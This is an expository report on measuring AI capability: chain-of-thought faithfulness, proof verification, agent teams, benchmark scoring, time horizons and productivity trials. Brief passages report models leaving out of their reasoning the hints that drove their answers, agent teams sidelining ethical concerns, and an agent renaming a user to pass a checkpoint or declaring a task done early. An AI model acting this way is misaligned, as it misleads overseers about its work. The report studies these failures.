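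- In factored decomposition, the model writes the subquestions but answers each in a fresh context that does not contain the original question. It then answers the original question using the results.

The researchers tested the faithfulness of the model's reasoning in three ways. First, they cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If it did, it probably did not need the rest of the reasoning. Second, they put a mistake in one step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. Third, they tried to bias the model, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. The model never mentioned such hints in the reasoning they read, so when an answer followed a hint, the reasoning had left out a cause of that answer.

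The figures below come from 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
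| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful method on all three tests, but it was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. It was 2.1 points more accurate than answering from worked examples without any reasoning. Some of the lost accuracy came from subquestions that made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them instead of rewording them.

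Putting the subquestions in a single text (the middle column) made the model more sensitive to planted mistakes, but also easier to mislead with a hint. The protection against hints therefore seems to come from the separate contexts, where the model answering a subquestion never sees the hint, rather than from the subquestions themselves. With a wrong hint in the prompt, factored decomposition goes from the least accurate of the three methods to the most accurate. After subtracting the accuracy each method loses to the hint, it scores about 73%, compared with 65% for chain of thought and 57% for subquestions in a single text.

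A model that follows its written steps will also follow a wrong one, when it might have answered correctly by ignoring them. Sensitivity to mistakes in the steps is therefore worth having only if somebody checks them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that all their measures are indirect, because they had no direct access to the model's real reasoning. The model they tested predates current reasoning models, which may behave differently.

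### Looking for errors at several sizes

More recent experiments have AI systems check finished mathematical proofs, where one serious error is enough to reject the whole proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) rejected a proof as soon as any of several checks found a fault. If a model notices a certain error in 30% of its readings, at least one of seven independent readings will catch it 92% of the time, but a majority of the seven will catch it only 13% of the time. The drawback is that this rule also rejects more correct proofs, 13% of them if each of the seven readings wrongly faults a correct proof 2% of the time.

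One study compared reading the whole proof repeatedly, reading each short chunk once, and using a progressive method. The progressive method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error, so it uses little computation on proofs with obvious faults. It gave the best results for the computation used. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, it raised the share of faulty proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but the share of correct proofs the model accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

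Part of that fall came from grading errors in the benchmark. Huang and colleagues reread 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but human graders had marked correct. Nine proofs contained critical errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and for the other two GPT-5's complaints were nonsense. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 complaints were nonsense. Rejecting a proof whenever any single check finds an error therefore requires checkers that rarely report false errors.

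*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a second stage to deal with invented errors. First, a model searches the whole solution, its halves and its quarters for possible errors. A validator then receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error, and decides whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The validator judges each error 16 times, and the system rejects the solution if enough of the 16 verdicts confirm any one error.

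The aim was to save experts' time without losing rare good solutions. If a share p of solutions is valid, and the system rejects a share r of the invalid ones and a share f of the valid ones, experts have to read

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) ÷ (p(1 − f))

solutions for each valid one they receive. Nie and colleagues held f to at most 5% and compared their system with a vote among 16 judgments of the whole solution. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b, a model they chose because it could not reliably solve such problems itself.

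| Problems | Vote on the whole solution | Proposed errors, checked one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Recent competitions (Hard2Verify) | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| Research problems (FirstProof-Eval) | 35.9% | 58.0% |

If one research solution in 20 were valid, experts would read about 14 solutions for each valid one after the vote and about nine after the two-stage check. The researchers set each method's threshold on the same solutions they tested it on, as Ought had done, so both methods' results are somewhat optimistic. The comparison between the methods is more reliable, and the two-stage check also did better on the research problems when both had the same computing budget.

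Splitting solutions into pieces smaller than quarters added little. The validator also needed to see the full solution, because a piece read alone can look wrong when an earlier line justifies it. Nie and colleagues found this problem in an existing method that checks self-contained blocks of a proof. Voting on the method's verdicts could not reject any invalid solutions without also rejecting valid ones. When a validator checked each reported error against the full proof, the method rejected 92.6% of invalid solutions and no valid ones.

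With stronger models, the system found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections. These results are much better than Ought's, but proofs are an easier case than film reviews because a checker can name a specific gap in a proof and the validator can read everything relevant to it.

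### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

The researchers in those experiments made sure that someone did the checking, but when agents divide up a job themselves, they can fail to assign anyone to check the finished product.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave business and software tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goals better than single agents did but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethical concerns, and other agents stopped emailing those who raised them. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

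*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the problem came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 cases among 100 test patients, catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

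The experiment compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager dividing it among eight programmers. The manager's team caught fewer cases than the single agent with every model. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a model's gap on either task from its capability or from its result on the other task.

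Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but only 4 points more once the researchers adjusted for these behaviours. This fits diffusion of responsibility well but does not prove it, because the researchers assigned agents to teams at random but only observed their behaviour afterwards. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its labels despite instructions to quote evidence for each one.

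Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Adding a group chat or telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked better. Averaged over the models, it raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points, slightly more than the single agent's advantage. A safety document that the manager wrote before dividing the work added 15 points by itself, apparently by making the programmers more cautious, since they tested no more than before. Combining the safety lead with the document added 32 points.

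Adding a lead helped much less in news recommendation. The single agent's advantage there was 12.4 points. A lead alone recovered 1.5 points, the document alone recovered 5.3, and both together recovered 8.5. Testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16% of the gap, so something besides diffusion of responsibility probably contributed. All the teams in the study ran Claude models. Shen and colleagues had found differences in only some scenarios with GPT-4.1, and with Claude Opus 4.5 the gap nearly vanished in consulting and sepsis treatment but remained in news recommendation.

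## What agent benchmarks count as success

Benchmark designers have to decide what counts as finishing a task before any agent starts. If nobody settles who decides when the work is finished, a team of agents can hand over a program that none of them has tested as a whole. Most designers score each task as pass or fail, give points for checkpoints along the way, or grade a long list of small requirements arranged in a tree.

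The simplest way to mark a task is all or nothing. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, a solution counts only if it passes tests that the original programmers wrote. The score is easy to understand, but a solution that fails because of one wrong line gets the same mark as an empty file.

### Points for unfinished tasks

*TheAgentCompany* has 175 tasks set in a fictional software company, where agents use internal websites and chat with simulated colleagues. Each task has checkpoints, which carry points according to their importance. Half of the score comes from these points and half from finishing the task.

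Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the 2025 results, finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. Under the scoring formula, this means it earned 2 × 39.3 − 30.3, or 48.3%, of the points. Finished tasks supplied 30.3 percentage points. The other 18 came from the 69.7% of tasks it left unfinished, so it earned about 26% of the points on those tasks on average. The same calculation gives 18% for GPT-4o, which finished 8.6% of the tasks. Gemini therefore finished more tasks and also got further with the ones it failed.

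The headline score alone does not show how many tasks an agent finished. An agent that earned 78.6% of the points on every task and finished none would also score 39.3%. These models are now old, but a newer agent's score is ambiguous in the same way unless its developers also publish the completion rate.

Checkpoints also have to test the right thing. In one task, an agent asked a colleague whom it should meet next, got a name, and then stopped, treating the task as complete. In another, an agent was supposed to question someone on the company's chat system but could not find them, so it renamed another user to match. A checkpoint that tested only for a message to someone with the right name would have given this agent the points.

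The benchmark also provides a little evidence on dividing execution between agents. With GPT-4o, a single agent finished 8.6% of the tasks, while a system that handed web browsing to a separate agent finished 4.0%. The browsing agent often ran out of steps, and when the main agent sent it back with a new plan, it often failed to continue from where it had stopped. The two systems differed in other ways too, so the division may not explain the whole gap.

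### A tree with 8,316 leaves

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) divided work much more finely in *PaperBench*. They asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. They worked with an author of each paper to split its results into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 "leaves", the pass-or-fail requirements at the bottom of the tree. Each branch gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the top score is the result for the paper.

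The score from a grading tree depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a paper reports one main result and five variations on it. The main branch has three leaves: the code exists (weight 1), the code runs (weight 1), and the numbers match the paper (weight 2). The other branch has five equally weighted leaves, one for each variation. If the main branch has three times the weight of the other, matching the main numbers is worth 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5% of the score, and each variation is worth 1/4 × 1/5, or 5%.

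Submission P runs the main experiment, gets the wrong numbers, and passes all five variations. Submission Q reproduces the main result and skips the variations.

| Weighting | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| All eight leaves equal | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Both branches equal | 75% | 50% |
| Main branch counts three times as much | 62.5% | 75% |

Q is the better replication for a reader who wants to know whether the paper's central claim holds. Q scores higher only in the last row, because somebody decided that the main result should count three times as much.

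A tree does have one advantage over a flat list, because a branch's share of the total stays fixed however many leaves it has. If the designer splits each variation into three leaves, and P passes them all, the scores in the bottom two rows stay the same. In a flat count, P would rise to 94% and Q would fall to 17%. *PaperBench* likewise gives every paper equal weight in the final average, although the rubrics range from 94 nodes to 2,551, counting branches as well as leaves. If every node counted equally instead, the paper with the largest rubric would make up more than a fifth of the score.

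PaperBench weights the parts of its rubric by importance, not difficulty, so an agent can earn credit for the easier parts. Some leaves of the rubric are graded on whether the code looks correct, others on whether it ran, and others on whether the results match. Matching results would be enough to define a replication, but Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds so that scores would improve gradually. A submission can therefore earn points without reproducing any result.

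A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on it and 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same agent software. Scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the code grade is a poor predictor of whether a replication will work.

Requiring full marks for a pass on *PaperBench* would be odd, because the original papers' own code is often incomplete or buggy and would probably not earn full marks.

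Grading so many leaves took human experts tens of hours per submission, so Starace and colleagues used a language model as the judge. It grades each leaf separately, given the paper, the rubric and up to ten relevant files. On leaves that people had also graded, it was right 83% of the time. If it wrongly passed 17% of bad leaves and failed 17% of good ones, a submission whose correct score was 5% would score about 20%, and averaging over more leaves would not remove the error. But one tested agent averaged only 2.6%, so the judge must wrongly pass far fewer than 17% of the leaves in very weak submissions.

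The results at launch also depended on how the agents worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially led o1 by 21.0% to 13.2%. When Starace and colleagues told the agents to work in small pieces and removed their ability to stop early, o1 led by 24.4% to 16.1%. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment can't show whether working in small pieces reversed the ranking.

### Code that passes its tests

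Like the rubrics for medical answers, agent benchmarks can miss a quality that nobody wrote into the test, however they give credit. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 gives an idea of how much this can matter. It tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 jobs from two large open-source software projects. The jobs had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and the agent attempted them without seeing the maintainers' tests.

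An AI agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR's staff then read 15 attempts, each at a different task, and judged that the project could accept none of them without substantial extra work.

| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
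| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The maintainers' tests check only for the kind of fault in the top row, and one of the four attempts that passed still had such a fault. The other faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, though each 25% in the last column is a single attempt.

METR applied a weakest-link rule, so a fault on any of the five criteria failed the whole attempt. Every attempt had at least three faults, 60% had at least four and 20% had all five, an average of 3.8 per attempt. Averaging the five criteria would therefore have given the agent 24% instead of zero.

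Repair time is a more useful measure for someone deciding whether to use the agent. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make the agent's code acceptable, or 26 minutes if the code had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole job, so code that scores zero can still contain much of the work. These are rough estimates by METR's staff, who compared the agent's code with the maintainers' solutions and did not ask the maintainers.

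The finding that code can pass its tests and still be unusable rests on four attempts in a METR sample, all of them unusable. If half of all passing code were ready to use, four unusable attempts in a row would still occur one time in 16. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed their tests were rejected because of code quality and breaches of project conventions. The summary is a weak source, but half is a more plausible general rate than the 100% in METR's sample.

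The two projects also had unusually strict standards. Both are mature and have many contributors, so they need thorough documentation and consistent formatting, whereas a script for personal use may need neither. METR used a basic agent and thinks better tools or instructions could narrow the gap.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 38% pass rate on jobs averaging 1.3 hours, which is roughly consistent with its time horizon of about an hour. If passing had required code that the project could accept, its time horizon on these jobs would have been far shorter.

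### Work products and whole projects

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 seemed to support opposite conclusions about how close AI had come to professional work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, and each task requires one bounded product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from the same occupation compared the AI's product with a professional's without knowing which was which. They judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, close to parity. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December.

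In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

A rough calculation suggests that task length alone does not explain a score as low as 2.5% on the freelance projects. Both benchmarks mark each task all-or-nothing, so longer tasks should lower the score. A *GDPval* task takes a professional about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects averaged 29 hours, with a median of 11.5. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent that succeeds on 47.6% of seven-hour tasks would succeed on about 30% of 11.5-hour projects. It would do at least that well on the shorter half of the projects, so its overall success rate should be at least 15%. This calculation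 treats every *GDPval* task as average in length and assumes that an hour of work is equally hard in both benchmarks.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the remaining difference. *GDPval* consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. The freelance projects include animation, architectural drawings, 3D models and video, where an agent has to use specialised software and check the result visually.

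An agent also fails if it produces a sound design but saves it in a corrupt or unusable file. Mazeika and colleagues found such failures along with unfinished and poor-quality work. The graders also answered different questions. An expert comparing two anonymous reports can prefer the AI's report even if both have faults, while an evaluator judging whether a client would accept the work may reject it for one serious fault. To isolate the effect of granularity, a study would have to cut the same freelance projects into smaller products and have the same graders judge both versions.

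In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Within 13 months, agents had gone from failing almost every project to succeeding on about two in five, with each project still scored as a whole.

An employer may still have a higher standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

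### Getting it right every time

Every score so far leaves open what happens when an agent tries the same task again. Repetition adds another level of aggregation, above steps and tasks. An evaluator who has four answers to one question can report the average, count the question as solved if any answer is right, or require all four to be right. If errors are independent, the results differ widely:

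| Chance of a right answer on one try | At least one of four right | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 13% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 97% | practically 100% | 89% |

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied these ideas to questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, so a model has to handle small changes to a question as well as repeated tries.

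The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they got every family right at least once. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the same models averaged 85.8%. Weaker models fell much further. Among 12 representative models, the share of families a model got right at least once ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, so a developer who looked only at the best of several tries would have seen almost no difference between them. The share a model got right consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

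As with the steps of a long task, it matters whether errors cluster. A model that always fails the same 3% of questions still scores 97% when all four tries at a question must be right. Users can learn to avoid those questions, which they can't do when errors are random.

Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. These figures therefore do not measure how often leading models fail on ordinary easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a business that uses models only for text might see far fewer failures.

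The right rule for counting success depends on how the answers are checked. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs needs only one correct proof among many attempts, while a company that lets an agent pay invoices unattended needs it to be right every time.

Comparisons between people and AI can mislead if the two sides are scored differently. On three *PaperBench* papers, people with or studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. The human score uses the best of three people on each paper, chosen after a week, whereas o1's score is an average over three runs. Using the best of o1's runs would have been fairer, although its runs varied so little that the people would probably still have led.

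Partial credit showed how the work progressed. The model scored higher than the people at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. If only a perfect replication had counted as a pass, both would almost certainly have scored zero throughout.

### Time horizons in November 2026

The time horizons of leading models have grown so much that METR struggles to measure them. The latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the long-run trend that Kwa and colleagues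 found in 2025.

A benchmark stops giving precise horizons when models pass nearly every task in it. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this point by March. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's 12-hour horizon in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which is about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months, so the estimate could not separate a small advance from a very large one. Long tasks are scarce, and METR more often has to guess how long they would take a person. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help with the scarcity but not with the guesswork.

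Errors in the human times affect the horizon directly. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon reported as 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

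The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. A possible exception is if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. They would have finished faster, making long tasks look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

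Equal proportional increases in human time may also not mean equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement, even though both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes, so this finding mostly affects how to read the earlier years of the trend.

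Task length is a poor measure for work that has no clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks in the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

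Designing an evaluation may take an expert no longer than some of the programming tasks that models now finish. Models may do better at programming because developers can automatically check code and reward correct answers during training, but can't automatically check whether an evaluation is worth running. Counting the useful designs also doesn't show how close the others came to being useful. METR could measure this by having its staff record what each design lacked and how long it would take to fix, as they did for the code that passed its tests.

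## Trials and field data on people working with AI

Benchmarks test AI systems working alone, but most people use AI for part of a job and do the rest themselves. Help with one part makes the whole job faster or better only if the person can use that help and the other parts don't delay it.

### A trial that supports two headlines

By early 2025, AI systems were beating biology experts on written questions. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). The research group Active Site then ran a trial to test whether novices could turn such answers into successful laboratory work.

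In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 novices to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three tasks that the researchers considered essential.

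| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Had the higher success rate | 4 of 5 tasks | 1 of 5 tasks |
| Had more people complete the step | 21 of 22 steps | 1 of 22 steps |

The difference in the top row is far from statistically significant, and so are most of the differences on single tasks. But the difference on the easiest core task is only just short of significance.

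The results are consistent because a person had to pass all three core tasks, so help with an easier task could not make up for the one on which the AI group did slightly worse. On that task, people with AI requested supplies sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Very few people finished everything, so chance could also explain why the AI group had the lower completion rate. With two more finishers in the AI group, it would have led by 7.8% to 6.6%. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and the forecasters they surveyed expected 27% and 12%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

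A study can fail to detect a real effect on a combined measure even when the relative effect is largest on that measure. Suppose AI makes people 20% more likely to complete each of three independent tasks, raising success rates from 60%, 35% and 30% to 72%, 42% and 36%. The share who complete all three then rises from 6.3% to 10.9%, a relative gain of 73%. But in groups of this size, about eight people would complete all three with AI and about five without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

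In the trial, AI gave novices no significant advantage, yet novices with AI got further at 21 of 22 steps. Both statements are accurate, but either can mislead. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the lack of a significant advantage doesn't show that AI is no help. The steps follow one another, so an early lead carries over to later ones and the 21 steps are not separate successes. Suppose 80 of 100 people with AI start a task, compared with 64 of 100 without it, and half of each group drops out at every later step. The AI group then leads by 40 to 32, 20 to 16 and 10 to 8, although AI only helped people start. In the trial, more people with AI did start the tasks.

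Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports both findings, which is fairer than reporting only one. Hong and colleagues also pooled results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates weakened the planned one, so the estimate is suggestive, not conclusive.

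Even the combined measure did not test the whole job. Participants did the tasks separately rather than as one workflow, and the researchers had already set up the laboratory and obtained the materials. The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, so it cannot set an upper limit on how much current models help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that AI substantially helped novices on eight sets of benchmark problems. This suggests that AI helps more with answering questions than with carrying out the work, although the two studies differ in too many ways to show this directly.

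### Faster coding and slower tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from early 2025 that measured the time to finish whole programming tasks. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

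Developers defined their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so using it could not make them look more productive by leading them to split the same work into more tasks. But the researchers asked for tasks of at most two hours and had developers split up longer ones, so the trial shows how AI affected short tasks, not whole projects.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

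A simple formula shows how faster coding can make a task slower. Let T be the time without AI, f the share of the task that AI speeds up, s the factor by which it does so, and c the time AI adds for prompting, waiting and checking:

time with AI = T × (1 − f + f ÷ s) + c

Suppose coding takes half of a 100-minute task and AI makes it twice as fast. The task would then take 75 minutes, but prompting, waiting and checking add 44 minutes, bringing the total to 119. A developer who timed only the coding would report a doubling of speed, even though the whole task took 19% longer. Even if AI wrote the code instantly and added no work, the task would still take 50 minutes. Estimating the time saved on the whole task therefore requires the share of the task that AI speeds up (f) and the work it adds (c), as well as the speedup (s). Studies of isolated coding exercises mostly measure s.

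The slowdown may apply only to early tools and to developers who knew their projects unusually well. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more reliable short summary than "AI slows down developers". The developers misjudged the direction of the effect even right after finishing the tasks, so surveys asking people how much time AI saves them are weak evidence.

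The follow-up suggests a speed-up but can't establish its size. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from August 2025 onwards. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 17% overall, but a trial that excluded that third would find no saving. METR therefore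 thinks its results probably understate the benefit.

Coding agents also made it harder to say how long a task took. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. If two one-hour tasks overlap completely, both are done in an hour, but adding up the task times gives two hours. Comparing what developers finish in a week would be fairer, but it would take many more developers to get a precise answer.

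In a newer pilot, METR instead gave everyone the same task, which was to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks in this design. But the study compares two AI models rather than work with and without AI, and it covers a single task with an easily measured result.

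### From lines of code to software that people use

Even a real saving on each task may not lead to more finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They counted output in progressively larger units, from commits (saved sets of related changes) to pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) to releases (packaged versions for users).

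The study compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For agents working alone, it shows what the agents added, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

| Unit counted | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
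|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228.2% | +741.3% | +658.3% |
| Files changed | +50.8% | +187.0% | +52.4% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +109.1% | +33.6% |
| Pull requests | +11.0% | +65.5% | +71.8% |
| Projects worked on | +13.6% | +25.5% | +13.8% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +20.3% | – |

The paper's headline result is that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and releases by 30%. These figures are sums across the commit and release rows, which combine results for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with results for people who adopted agents in 2025. No single group of developers therefore had a 180% increase.

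The percentages are also averages over developers, so they don't measure growth in total output. In Demirer and colleagues' example, one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110. The average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. This matters here because the least active developers had the largest percentage gains.

The release figures cover fewer people, because the researchers could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tool. For Claude Code, that was 2,800 of about 17,300 developers. If these developers were busier than average, their commits probably rose by less than the table suggests, and part of the gap between the rise in commits and the rise in releases would come from comparing different people. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because among the most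 active quarter of developers, agents working alongside them raised commits by 62%, three times the rise in releases.

There are several other possible explanations for why so much more code led to so few more releases:

- **Longer code.** AI may use more lines to do the same job. This could explain much of the drop from lines to files, but not the drop from commits to releases.
- **Smaller units.** Developers with AI might save their work more often, which would inflate the number of commits relative to releases. But the average number of lines per commit did not fall.
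- **Delay.** A release can come months after the code, and the effect on releases did build gradually. Thirty weeks may be too short to see all of it.
- **Human bottlenecks.** People still have to review the code, fit it into the project and decide when to release it.

Demirer and colleagues favour human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work that AI has not changed. If output at one stage is G times its earlier level, their best fit to the autocomplete data puts the next stage at

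(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times its earlier level. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.55 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. Applying it four more times gives 1.09 times as many releases, compared with a measured 1.10. According to this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59%.

Longer code could produce a similar curve, so the close fit does not show that people are the bottleneck. The largest drop is between lines and files, where longer code would have the most effect. The increase in files with agents was also far above the model's 59% limit, so agents must help with later stages too, as Demirer and colleagues recognise.

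The researchers also tried to rule out that people adopt new tools at the start of busy periods. Adopting Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, was followed by a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if busy periods caused all of that rise, they would explain only a fraction of the 109% rise with agents. Studies with other designs find much smaller effects. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a gain of only 3.6% by the end of 2024, before coding agents were common, and all of it went to experienced programmers.

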